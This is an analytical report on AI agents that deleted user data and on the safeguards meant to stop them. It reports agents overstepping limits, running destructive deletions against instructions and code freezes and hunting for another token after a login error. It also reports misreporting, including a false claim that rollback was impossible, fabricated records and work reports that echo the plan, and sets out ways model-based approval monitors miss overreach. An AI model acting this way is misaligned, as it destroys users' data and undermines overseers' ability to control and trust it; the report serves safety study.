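OpenClaw's harness compares each incoming message with a list of stop phrases before the model sees it. If the whole message matches one, the harness aborts the run. Any other message goes to the model as ordinary text, however urgent it is.

In February 2026, before *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* replaced the code, OpenClaw recognised only the command `/stop` and six single words as requests to stop: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". It ignored capitalisation, but did not recognise a word followed by an exclamation mark. One of the project's automated tests checked that "stop please" would not abort a run.

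| Entire message | Old code | Version 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | Aborts the run | Aborts the run |
| stop! | Ordinary text | Aborts the run |
| please stop | Ordinary text | Aborts the run |
| STOP OPENCLAW!!! | Ordinary text | Aborts the run |
| do not do that | Ordinary text | Aborts the run |
| stop deleting my emails | Ordinary text | Ordinary text |

The new version came out at 02:59 UTC on 25 February, about two days after Yue's post. Its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) don't mention her, but the timing and an example like "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" suggest that her case prompted the change. If so, her messages probably failed because they contained more than one word. A bare "stop" should have worked even in the old version, unless something else was broken.

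The new version still requires the whole message to match. This keeps a request such as "stop the newsletter from arriving" from aborting an unrelated job, but the agent also doesn't abort when someone describes what should stop, as people in a hurry often do. The matching could reasonably be much looser, because an unnecessary abort usually means repeating a few minutes of work.

### What happens to a message that isn't a stop phrase

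An ordinary message has to wait if the agent is busy. openskynet, a separately maintained offshoot of OpenClaw, has what looks like an older copy of OpenClaw's documentation. Under the default setting in that copy, "collect", the harness holds new messages until the current run ends and then passes them to the model together. If Yue's copy used this setting, the model would have read her messages only after it had finished with the inbox. According to the same documentation, the typing indicator appears as soon as a message joins the queue, so a user could easily think the agent was reading the message.

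The default has since changed. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the harness now tries to pass a new message into a run in progress, but it doesn't interrupt a tool call that has already started. OpenClaw says users can instead choose a setting that makes every new message abort the run.

Suppose an agent deletes 600 emails in 20 tool calls of 30 emails, each taking six seconds. The owner types "please stop" after eight seconds, but the harness doesn't recognise the phrase. Under "collect", the model receives the message after two minutes, when all 600 emails are gone. Under the newer default, it receives the message when the second call ends, at 12 seconds. By then 60 emails are gone, and the other 540 survive if the model obeys. A recognised stop phrase would limit the loss to about 40 emails if the abort also cuts off the running call.

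If the agent had instead written one script to delete all 600 in a single call, the newer default would have saved none of them, because the message would have waited for the call to end, as a typed message does in Claude Code. When an agent works efficiently, with few long calls, a typed message has fewer chances to reach the model.

### How a summary can lose an instruction

Yue had told the agent to confirm before acting. She thinks it began deleting because the software lost that instruction when it summarised the conversation. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she blamed the size of her real inbox.

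Everything the agent reads, including every email, takes up space in the model's context window. When the window is nearly full, the software condenses the older part of the conversation, a step developers call compaction.

Suppose the window holds 100,000 words and an email averages 200. A test inbox of 50 emails takes up 10,000 words, so the user's instruction stays in the window word for word, however many weeks the testing lasts. A real inbox of 2,000 emails is 400,000 words, so the software has to summarise several times. The first summary might read "The user wants the inbox cleaned up; 450 emails reviewed so far". It keeps the task and the progress but drops the condition, so the window no longer contains any request to confirm. Yue's weeks of successful tests gave her no evidence about this failure, because a small inbox can't produce it.

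Her explanation fits what happened but remains unproven. According to Particle.news, the screenshots also show the agent acknowledging that it had violated her instructions. If a summary had erased the instruction, the agent could have known about it only from some other text, perhaps a reminder from Yue. But the acknowledgement may not show that the agent still had the instruction, since agents readily agree when a user accuses them of something, as Replit's did with Lemkin. OpenClaw stores transcripts that its users can open, so those on the Mac mini would probably show whether a summary erased the instruction.

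Standing instructions in a file are safer from this failure if the harness adds the file to the model's input each time, but the agent may still not follow them. Lemkin kept such a file, and his agent broke the freeze anyway.

### Ending the process

Ending the processes on the Mac mini let Yue stop the agent without its cooperation. A typed request works only if the model reads it and complies. A stop phrase or stop button doesn't depend on the model, but the harness has to recognise it. When a user kills the process, the operating system ends the program itself, and the agent can't start any more deletions.

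The drawback is that someone has to reach the computer. An agent controlled by phone is most useful when its owner is elsewhere, which is also when the owner can't easily kill it. Yue was close enough to run to her Mac mini. If she had been on a train, she would have needed a remote connection to it or a way to revoke the agent's access to her email account.

Killing the agent also doesn't necessarily end the processes it has started. The Cursor user's agent was launching processes on other machines over SSH. Closing Cursor would have prevented new commands, but tests already running could have continued, and the user would have had to log in to each machine to stop them.

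## How far can the published accounts be trusted?

Outsiders can judge Yue's case only from her post and some screenshots. Most of the other accounts are similarly limited to users' descriptions and screenshots, short company statements, and explanations that the agents wrote when users questioned them afterwards.

### What the evidence consists of

Users often can't tell whether data that has vanished from their screens is permanently lost. Lemkin, Gupta and Crane all announced losses that turned out to be recoverable. They probably believed what they wrote, since each corrected himself in public.

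Companies can also be wrong about whether deleted data is recoverable. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway customer wrote that they had deleted the wrong volume on 13 April 2026, and a Railway employee answered that such a deletion was immediate and permanent. About two weeks later, Abdelwahab wrote that Railway keeps off-site backups for every customer. Either those backups couldn't help in this case or the employee didn't know about them.

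The evidence is strongest where people with opposing interests agree. Crane blamed Railway and had contacted lawyers, while Abdelwahab was defending it, but both published the same delete request and wrote that the agent had found the token in a file. Most other incidents have no second party to confirm the account.

| Incident | Evidence for the commands | What depends on the agent's word |
|---|---|---|
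| Replit, July 2025 | Screenshots of the chat | Which command ran, and that the database already looked empty |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | A purported record of the whole session | That `mkdir` had failed |
| Cursor, drive C | The command, copied word for word | Very little |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Grigorev's timeline, with quoted messages | Very little |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The request, published by both sides | Why the agent chose to delete a volume |
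| Antigravity, July 2026 | The agent's apology | The command itself |

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared 253 records of agent incidents with the most detailed source available for each, such as a company's postmortem or the victim's own account. Software agents did the reading, and a person decided the cases they couldn't settle. The check confirmed 168 records as they stood and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed and two contradicted their sources. In one of those two, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found that human error was the cause.

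About 30% of the records contained a mistake, though usually a small one. But the check can't catch errors in the original source. A record that accurately copied Gupta's first post would have passed, even though his files were still on the disk.

### What happens when a user asks an agent why it did something

Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the volume and presented the reply as "the agent on the record, in writing", as if the agent remembered the event. A language model has no such memory. When a user asks a question, the harness sends the model the conversation so far, including the question, and the model continues the text one word or part of a word at a time. The conversation contains the commands, their output and perhaps some of the model's written reasoning, but no record of the calculations that made the delete command more likely than the alternatives.

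Those calculations may not be entirely lost. When the model processes the same conversation again, it reproduces many of the same internal values, which could influence its answer. But the answer doesn't have to draw on them. The model can also produce a convincing answer as an outsider would, by reading the transcript and writing what someone in that position might plausibly say. If the software has condensed the conversation, or the user has switched to another model, the answer can only come from an outsider's reading.

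The wording of the question also matters. In a small test, *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) asked three older models to explain another agent's demonstrably wrong action. In 51 of 60 cases the model gave a fluent justification, such as that the action saved money. Crane and Lemkin had already described their agents' actions as disasters when they asked about them, and the replies were equally fluent self-condemnation. Neither kind of reply is good evidence of what caused the action.

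### How well explanations match behaviour

Researchers don't yet know whether a model has any information about itself that an outsider couldn't work out. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested this with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. A model wrote a sentence at a low or high temperature and then judged which it had been. Other models judged the same sentence from the same prompt. A model that could detect its own setting should have been more accurate than the others, but according to a review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models did no better on themselves than on other models.

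Other experiments give a more favourable result. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model, then checked whether the model's description of its own state reflected the change. Sometimes it did, so accurate self-reports are possible, but the ability was inconsistent. Some studies have also trained models to describe internal values and found that a model describes its own values better than another model does. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this follows from the architecture, because a model already works in its own internal format, while another model has to translate it.

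Another way to test a model's explanation is to change the prompt. According to *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a faithful explanation should mention an added phrase if the phrase changes the model's decision, and shouldn't mention it if the decision stays the same. Models often fail this test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, reports that when researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. The overview compares this with psychology experiments from the 1970s, in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes.

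A model's explanations can still help predict its behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict how a model would behave, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points but, for the best models, corrected only about a third of the wrong ones. The tests also covered general patterns in a model's decisions, whereas Crane wanted the cause of one action.

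Agents' ordinary work summaries are incomplete as well. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analyzes 5,851 real coding sessions with 355,942 tool calls. The agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and someone with only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of what the agent had done. The further an agent strayed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work. This is worrying when the agent writes the incident report, as it did for the Cursor user, because departures from the plan are what an investigator most needs to find.

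### "Panicked" and "I guessed"

Lemkin could check some of what Replit's agent told him against the chat, and the rollback disproved the agent's claim that it had destroyed every version of the database. The agent also wrote that it had panicked. No log could confirm that directly, though any reasoning the agent wrote before the command might show what it was responding to. A person in this position would typically say they had panicked, so a model could easily have produced the word from the transcript alone.

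Wang and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation for the loss. They gave agents built on current models a bug to fix in a demonstration application under a code freeze, where the automated tests used the production database. The control version differed only in that the tests used a temporary database. The agents wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database, while the records survived in all 15 control sessions. The researchers' rules forbade adding any pressure that the original report didn't mention, so an agent can cause this kind of loss while just doing its task. But the destructive step in their version was running the tests, not the database push that Replit's agent named, and the models were newer. The results therefore support the shared database as a cause but don't establish what happened on the night of 17 July.

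The PocketOS confession contains more claims that someone could check. The agent wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation, that it hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. The session log would show whether these claims are true, because it would include any page the agent opened and any message Crane sent. But Crane published only the confession and the agent's delete request, not the log. The agent also called deleting a volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", which turned out to be wrong, because Railway recovered the data.

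The agent's own statement is the only evidence that it "guessed" the deletion would affect staging alone. Replaying the session with an added line saying that the volume held live data could test this. If the agent still deleted the volume, the guess wasn't the cause. Crane's post doesn't describe such a test. Abdelwahab also wrote that the agent had thought deletion was a reasonable step, but he probably took this from Crane's account, because Railway would have received the request and not the agent's reasoning in Cursor. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to take the details "with a grain of salt" because the chatbot had supplied some of them.

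### How retellings drift

ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), published three days after Crane's post, dated the deletion to "Friday, April 25, 2026". April 25 was a Saturday, so the article apparently combined the weekday of the deletion with the date of Crane's post. It also reported his 30-hour wait for an answer as the time it took to restore the business.

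Retellings also attach details to the wrong event, as they did with Lemkin's "eleven times in ALL CAPS". The agent invented the 4,000 people before the deletion, but CodePipelines, a website about software tools, reports that it created about 4,000 entries afterward and gives it a motive, "to patch a count mismatch". CodePipelines also reports that a team had asked the agent to "clean up the database". As far as his posts show, Lemkin had made no such request.

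Crane did something similar with another user's case, writing that a Cursor employee had "publicly acknowledged" a critical bug in plan mode. The employee had only written that the user's report looked like one.

Retellings often leave out the recovery. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin restored the database by 19 July 2025. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* says Grigorev "lost 2.5 years of data" but doesn't mention that AWS restored it a day later. OECD's PocketOS entry likewise reports "significant data loss". Its entry on the photographer's drive, *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive*, also calls the loss irreversible, which fits because recovery software had failed.

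### How the databases collect their entries

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, produces these entries largely by machine, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Two language models, one after the other, then sort the AI-related events into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could have occurred) and unrelated news. A third model writes the title and summary from three articles, which the system picks mainly by the standing of their publishers.

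The model writes the summary when the event enters the monitor, and the system adds related articles for only four days, so a recovery that becomes public later may never reach the summary. Grigorev had his data back before he published his account, so timing can't explain his entry. The articles, or the model that summarised them, probably concentrated on the deletion. The OECD says it doesn't independently verify the articles. Its methodology page gives the monitor's output as around 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another.

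The AI Incident Database relies more on people. Anyone can submit a report, and entries name the editor responsible. *Incident 1152*, on Replit, collects five press reports under a cautious description that often uses the word "reportedly". It mentions that the agent wrongly claimed a rollback was impossible, which the OECD's summary omits. According to one of the five headlines, however, the agent deleted a "codebase", which is the program and not the data. *Incident 1469* covers PocketOS and notes that Railway helped recover the data. Software assigns some of the labels for types of risk, and according to an article on the database's own site, the classification tool still makes mistakes.

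Human editing depends on which reports reach the editor. The AI Incident Database entry on Gupta includes only one press report and not his retraction, although the editor's note links to the GitHub page where he posted it.

### Why no collection can give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of harmful deletions divided by a measure of use, such as the number of actions agents took. Suppose one product has 40 reported deletions in ten million sessions and another has 10 in half a million. The first had 4 deletions per million sessions and the second had 20, so the product with fewer reports is five times as dangerous. The public databases contain the number of reported deletions but not the number of sessions, which only the companies know.

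The count of deletions is unreliable too, because successful vetoes mostly go unreported. A developer who sees `rm -rf ~/` in an approval prompt and refuses it has lost nothing, so has little reason to post about it. Grigorev's first veto, which stopped the agent from creating a hundred unnecessary resources, is public only because the same agent deleted his database later that night.

Dramatic cases attract far more attention than ordinary ones. According to ChatAI, Crane's post had 4.5 million views. The forum thread about a Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume eleven days earlier got one reply. The OECD research paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks how media attention moves between themes, and a rise in its numbers may reflect more harm or just more interest from journalists.

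Some reported losses may never have happened. In May 2026 a Railway customer, danniel-porto, complained in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's own agent had erased his data. Railway's support bot replied that his screenshots showed the changes as "Discarded", so the data should still be there. He didn't reply in the thread, and the bot could be wrong, but an incident database that collected only his first message would count a deletion.

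*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily incident data can mislead. It contains 487 records, including 336 in which an agent built on generative AI took the action. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents and in only 8% of those for agents that needed approval. This difference does not show that approval prevents most harm, because the records combine accidents and attacks with laboratory demonstrations and security researchers' warnings, which rarely involve real harm. The group that needed approval contained just one accident and one real-world attack, against 33 such records for the fully autonomous group. The catalogue also leaves out any accidents that approval prompts prevented and uneventful sessions without prompts. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using it to estimate failure rates or the effect of safeguards,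 and note that NASA applies the same caution to its collection of voluntary aviation safety reports.

Estimating how often agents fail requires a sample that includes sessions in which nothing went wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions, whether or not anyone had complained publicly. Of the problems it found, 2.87% were errors in operating the computer, such as wrong paths and malformed commands, the kind of mistake that emptied the Cursor user's drive. The agents corrected about a fifth of these errors themselves. Companies that log their own agents' actions can also measure, for example, what share of those actions are irreversible.

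## Would asking for approval have prevented these losses?

An approval prompt makes the agent wait for an answer, however fast it works, and in some of these cases that would probably have prevented the loss. Shlegeris's agent would have stopped at one of its first commands and still been waiting when he came back ten minutes later. The photographer who lost his D drive under Turbo mode would at least have had a chance to read the path before the command ran.

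Public complaints seem to support asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had let actions run without approval. But those users had a reason to turn the prompts off, since they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31 reports the tool did ask, but the prompt showed only a command, not its effect on the files. So whether prompts help depends on whether people leave them on and understand what they are approving.

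### How people use the prompts they have

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions in the company's Claude Code and on its public API, which other firms use to build agents. New users let Claude Code run on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the time they had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to a summary by Blockchain News.

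The software company Cosmic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and step in when needed. That's plausible, but people who approve each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, while people who don't have to interrupt the agent, so some of the extra interruptions may just replace refusals. People who reach 750 sessions are also not a random sample of those who start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of the study, includes Anthropic's caveat that Claude Code asked for manual approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting the settings to suit their preferences.

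Switching from refusing actions to interrupting the agent protects less well against deletions, because someone who interrupts one turn in eleven would still have been too late to save Crane's database.

According to Cosmic, the study also found that 0.8% of actions were irreversible and that 73% had some human involvement. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take four irreversible ones. Most of those could be harmless, since sending an email is also irreversible. The 0.8% is also based on a judgement of whether each action looked irreversible, and several deletions in this report looked irreversible but weren't.

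Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic thinks a rate that high suggests many people click without reading. The rate alone doesn't show this, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic also doesn't state how many prompts the 97% covers.

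It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they do object when they have something they can judge. Some of the rejected plans may have raised no safety concern, because users may simply have wanted a different feature. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node script, and a script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed altogether.

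Interviews and surveys give similar evidence. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and giving up on reviewing them because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The paper warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because some tools might learn from past approvals which questions to stop asking, even if the user approved only out of fatigue.

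### What people catch when a dangerous command appears

To measure how much attention people pay to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

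These testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers guarding a live database might do better. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the experiment to justify replacing the prompts. Even so, if real developers were four times as attentive, they would still miss almost half of such commands.

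People did much better in a browser game where they approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. Players missed a third of the threats overall but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as `rm -rf /`. Anthropic's testers, also shown clearly dangerous commands, missed 86% of them.

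The players knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. The testers saw one bad command among many ordinary ones, which is much closer to a working day. The players' vigilance also led to false alarms. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which normally just deletes the output of an earlier build, 45% of the time. Blocking every command would catch every threat, but the agent couldn't do any work. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

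People still approve many unwanted actions when the prompts are clearly worded. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language. The 34 people who were asked to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, though the task didn't require it. Nothing real was at stake here either, and 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone much, so the results show roughly how people perform while they are fresh.

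In two other experiments, people supervised an agent's work without approving individual commands. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks each to do with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 errors. They handed in the other 43 uncorrected, and in 34 of those cases they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants who caught an error spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who didn't. The errors were faulty code rather than destructive actions, but the participants were in a similar position to Grigorev, who saw a message that looked fine and accepted it.

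*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested 22 people with Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites for people. Participants watched recordings of the agent on pages designed to manipulate visitors, and skipped ahead when they disagreed with its actions. Overseeing the agent helped people avoid more of the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention. Because they were watching recordings, they had no time limit for objecting, so the result shows that people can spot manipulation but not that they can do it in time.

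### Why a reliable agent is hard to watch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an essay about pilots and plant operators. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask the person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge cited older experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention on a source where very little happened. Operators also lose the practice they need to take over when the machine fails. She thought a person couldn't monitor a machine that makes decisions faster than the person can check them.

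The half-hour limit applies most directly to someone watching an agent in auto-approve mode. Approval prompts are supposed to keep people attentive by making them act each time. But the act is always the same keystroke, and if the right answer has been "yes" for weeks, approving becomes automatic. A reliable agent makes this worse, because its user has less reason to read every prompt than a developer whose agent makes a serious mistake every hour.

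*Looks Fine to Me* contains some evidence that people may not stay alert for long after a visible failure. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group included only six people, so the size of the gap is unreliable. Lemkin saw the agent overwrite his database on 13 July, so he had four days to become less alert before it deleted the data.

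### Two hundred prompts a day

Suppose a developer gets 200 approval prompts a day, one of them for a destructive command. She needs ten seconds to read a prompt properly and one second to approve it without reading, and she always recognises the destructive command when she reads it.

| How she answers | Time per day | Destructive commands approved in 20 working days | Share of prompts she approves |
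|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt | 33 minutes 20 seconds | 0 of 20 | 99.5% |
| Reads one in ten, at random | 6 minutes 20 seconds | 18 of 20, on average | 99.95% |
| Approves by habit | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 20 of 20 | 100% |

A developer who reads every approval prompt spends about eleven hours a month doing so, not counting the time it takes to get back to her work. Approving by habit takes ten fewer hours. The approval rates in the last column are almost identical, so we can't tell from Anthropic's 97% approval rate which kind of developer its users are. Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in seven, the same share a developer would catch if she read one prompt in seven.

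The numbers are plausible. Anthropic describes dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day, and Yan's participants took about eight seconds per prompt, close to the ten assumed here. The weakest assumption is the share of bad commands, since one destructive command a day is a lot. If there were one a month, the developer would still spend eleven hours that month reading 4,000 commands to refuse one. Developers who skip the reading are making an understandable choice, because on any given day it would almost certainly catch nothing.

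Somebody also has to plan for those eleven hours of work. Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found supervising agents demanding even when their workload had gone down, and the paper recommends that managers count supervision as part of the job. Nolan quotes an unnamed Amazon engineer who thought colleagues had become so reliant on AI that they had essentially stopped reviewing code.

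### What the prompts would have shown

A developer who reads every approval prompt can still only refuse commands she recognises as harmful. Most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). In some of these cases that was enough to recognise the danger, but in others it was useless.

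An approval prompt would probably have saved Lemkin's database, because he had forbidden all changes and would have refused even a command he couldn't interpret. If he hadn't forbidden changes, he would have had little basis for refusing, because the name of a stored script reveals very little about what it does. The threat that players of the scalex.dev game missed most often was also a stored script. They approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, although the log just above the prompt displayed the script, which sent data to an outside server.

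Crane's case is less clear. Someone who expected the agent to fix a password might well have asked why it was deleting a volume, but perhaps not if they assumed the volume belonged to staging. Yue, who expected questions, would surely have stopped the first deletion she didn't like, but if the agent had asked about each of several hundred emails, she might not have stopped the two-hundredth.

An approval prompt would probably not have saved the data of Grigorev, Gupta or the Cursor user who lost drive C, because each command would have looked right to them.

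### Asking only about dangerous actions

The harness could ask for approval less often. If it prompted the developer in the example only for destructive commands, she would get one question a day and could spend five minutes on it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes roughly this approach, in which low-risk actions go ahead without approval, risky ones need it, and some are never allowed.

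Dangerous commands are hard to tell apart from routine ones. A rule that covers every `rm` would have caught the command that erased the Mac user's home directory, but it would also stop the agent each time it clears out temporary files, and the developer would again have to approve routine commands. A rule that covers only commands with recognisably destructive names would miss `npm run db:push` and Gupta's `move`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run any code in the script.

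Fewer prompts also may not make people think harder about each one. Yan had a second group of participants set rules in advance (allow, ask or never) for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This cut the prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% for participants who were asked about everything. The second group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the requests. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already dealt with the risky actions. A third group, for whom a model screened out the harmless actions, saw ten prompts and blocked 53.9%, no better than the group that saw all 18.

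The simulated day took only a few minutes, so these results don't rule out that fewer prompts help over a long day. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the group with rules, so the groups weren't fully random. Still, "ask me only when it matters" seems to help less than its supporters think. Only the 16 "never" rules held, because they gave nobody the chance to approve the action.

Users could also approve the plan once instead of approving each step. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users do examine plans. But a plan describes what is intended, and nobody intended any of these deletions. A plan to remove the duplicate servers would have looked sensible to Grigorev, and "delete the temporary folder" would have looked fine to the Cursor user.

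### Letting a second model answer

The other option is to have a model decide whether to approve actions, since it doesn't get tired. In Claude Code's auto mode, the model that reviews risky actions sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them.

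In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the planted commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had let through. Its block rate did not change with session length. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found the case for auto mode persuasive but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still get through.

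Anthropic's earlier test was tougher. The reviewing model let through about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls from employees. At these rates, the developer in the example would have about 16 harmless commands blocked in a month, and three or four of her 20 destructive ones would get through. That's far better than approving by habit but worse than reading every command. Anthropic also concluded that auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who really does check each action.

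Most of the misses happened because the model misjudged permission. It usually recognised that an action was dangerous but then mistook something in the conversation for consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't authorised the agent to overwrite the project's history. This mistake is worrying for the cases in this report because Grigorev had asked for a deletion and Crane's agent had been told to fix something. But one of the examples Anthropic wrote the rules for is an agent that hits a login error and starts searching files for another token, which is almost exactly what happened at PocketOS.

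Other companies report similar numbers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Auto-review, an optional mode in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Auto-review refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its task, and approved 99.1% of real requests from OpenAI's own staff. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. Auto-review refused seven of those 720 actions, and the agent found another way in four cases, so a person had to answer only three questions. Cursor says that about 7% of chats in its own Auto-review mode lead to at least one interruption.

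All of these figures come from companies testing their own products, and an independent test gave a much worse result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios from running servers, auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. This was partly because edits to files inside the project skip the reviewing model, so an agent could cause a risky change by editing a file. Ambiguous cases are harder than typical ones, and the test probably predates the August version, since the article quotes Anthropic's older 93% figure. But these losses happened in ambiguous situations, which are the ones where human reviewers need help.

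Refusing permission may not stop an agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route. OpenAI considers this a benefit when the other route is safer, but stops the session after repeated refusals in case it isn't. Claude Code returns to manual approval prompts after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. The person then has to make the hardest decisions with little practice, which is roughly the situation Bainbridge described.

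### What the tools ask by default in late 2026

Claude Code no longer asks about each action by default on most individual and team plans. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen a different setting. In August the mode was still optional for large companies and for customers who reach Claude through cloud providers, but Anthropic planned to make it their default too. On 22 October the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would also start in auto mode by default a week later on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important production systems themselves.

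Codex still asks a person for approval by default. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions page, recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks. In this mode the agent can read and edit files in its workspace and run routine local commands, but must ask before using the internet or going outside the workspace. Desktop app users must turn on Auto-review or full access in the settings before they can select either. OpenAI's developer documentation also names the user as the default reviewer.

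This default depends on where an action takes effect, not on the command's name, which suits several of these cases. Crane's agent would have had to ask before contacting Railway, and an agent trying to empty a whole drive would have had to ask before leaving the project folder. But an agent that deletes the project's own files never crosses the boundary, so the user may not see a prompt.

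## Which safeguards give people more time or make deletions reversible?

Since people often approve dangerous commands, a good safeguard has to work even when nobody recognises the danger. Railway, Replit and Grigorev adopted several such measures after their incidents. Some keep deleted data for a while, and others put live data where the agent can't change it. Each protects against only some of the ways agents have deleted data.

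### Undo periods

After an agent deleted PocketOS's database on 24 April 2026, Railway gave customers 48 hours to cancel deletions made through its API, as it already did for deletions made in its dashboard. It also began to delay the deletion of backups, according to Abdelwahab. A Railway representative confirmed the 48-hour period in the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by a customer called sungkhum. Another customer had already set up an additional backup after reading Crane's post.

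A similar delay at AWS would have helped Grigorev in February 2026. He noticed the loss soon after the command finished, so he could have cancelled the database deletion himself instead of waiting a day for AWS to restore a snapshot. He would still have had to rebuild the servers and network, but that went fairly quickly.

Railway's delay starts only when someone deletes a volume, so it would not have helped Lemkin in July 2025, when Replit's agent apparently emptied tables in a database that continued to exist. Similarly, an agent that runs `DROP TABLE bookings` on a Railway database deletes the bookings but leaves the volume in place, so the delay never starts. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, a customer who removes a whole production database by mistake has seven days to ask support to restore it, but has to recover lost rows or tables in another way.

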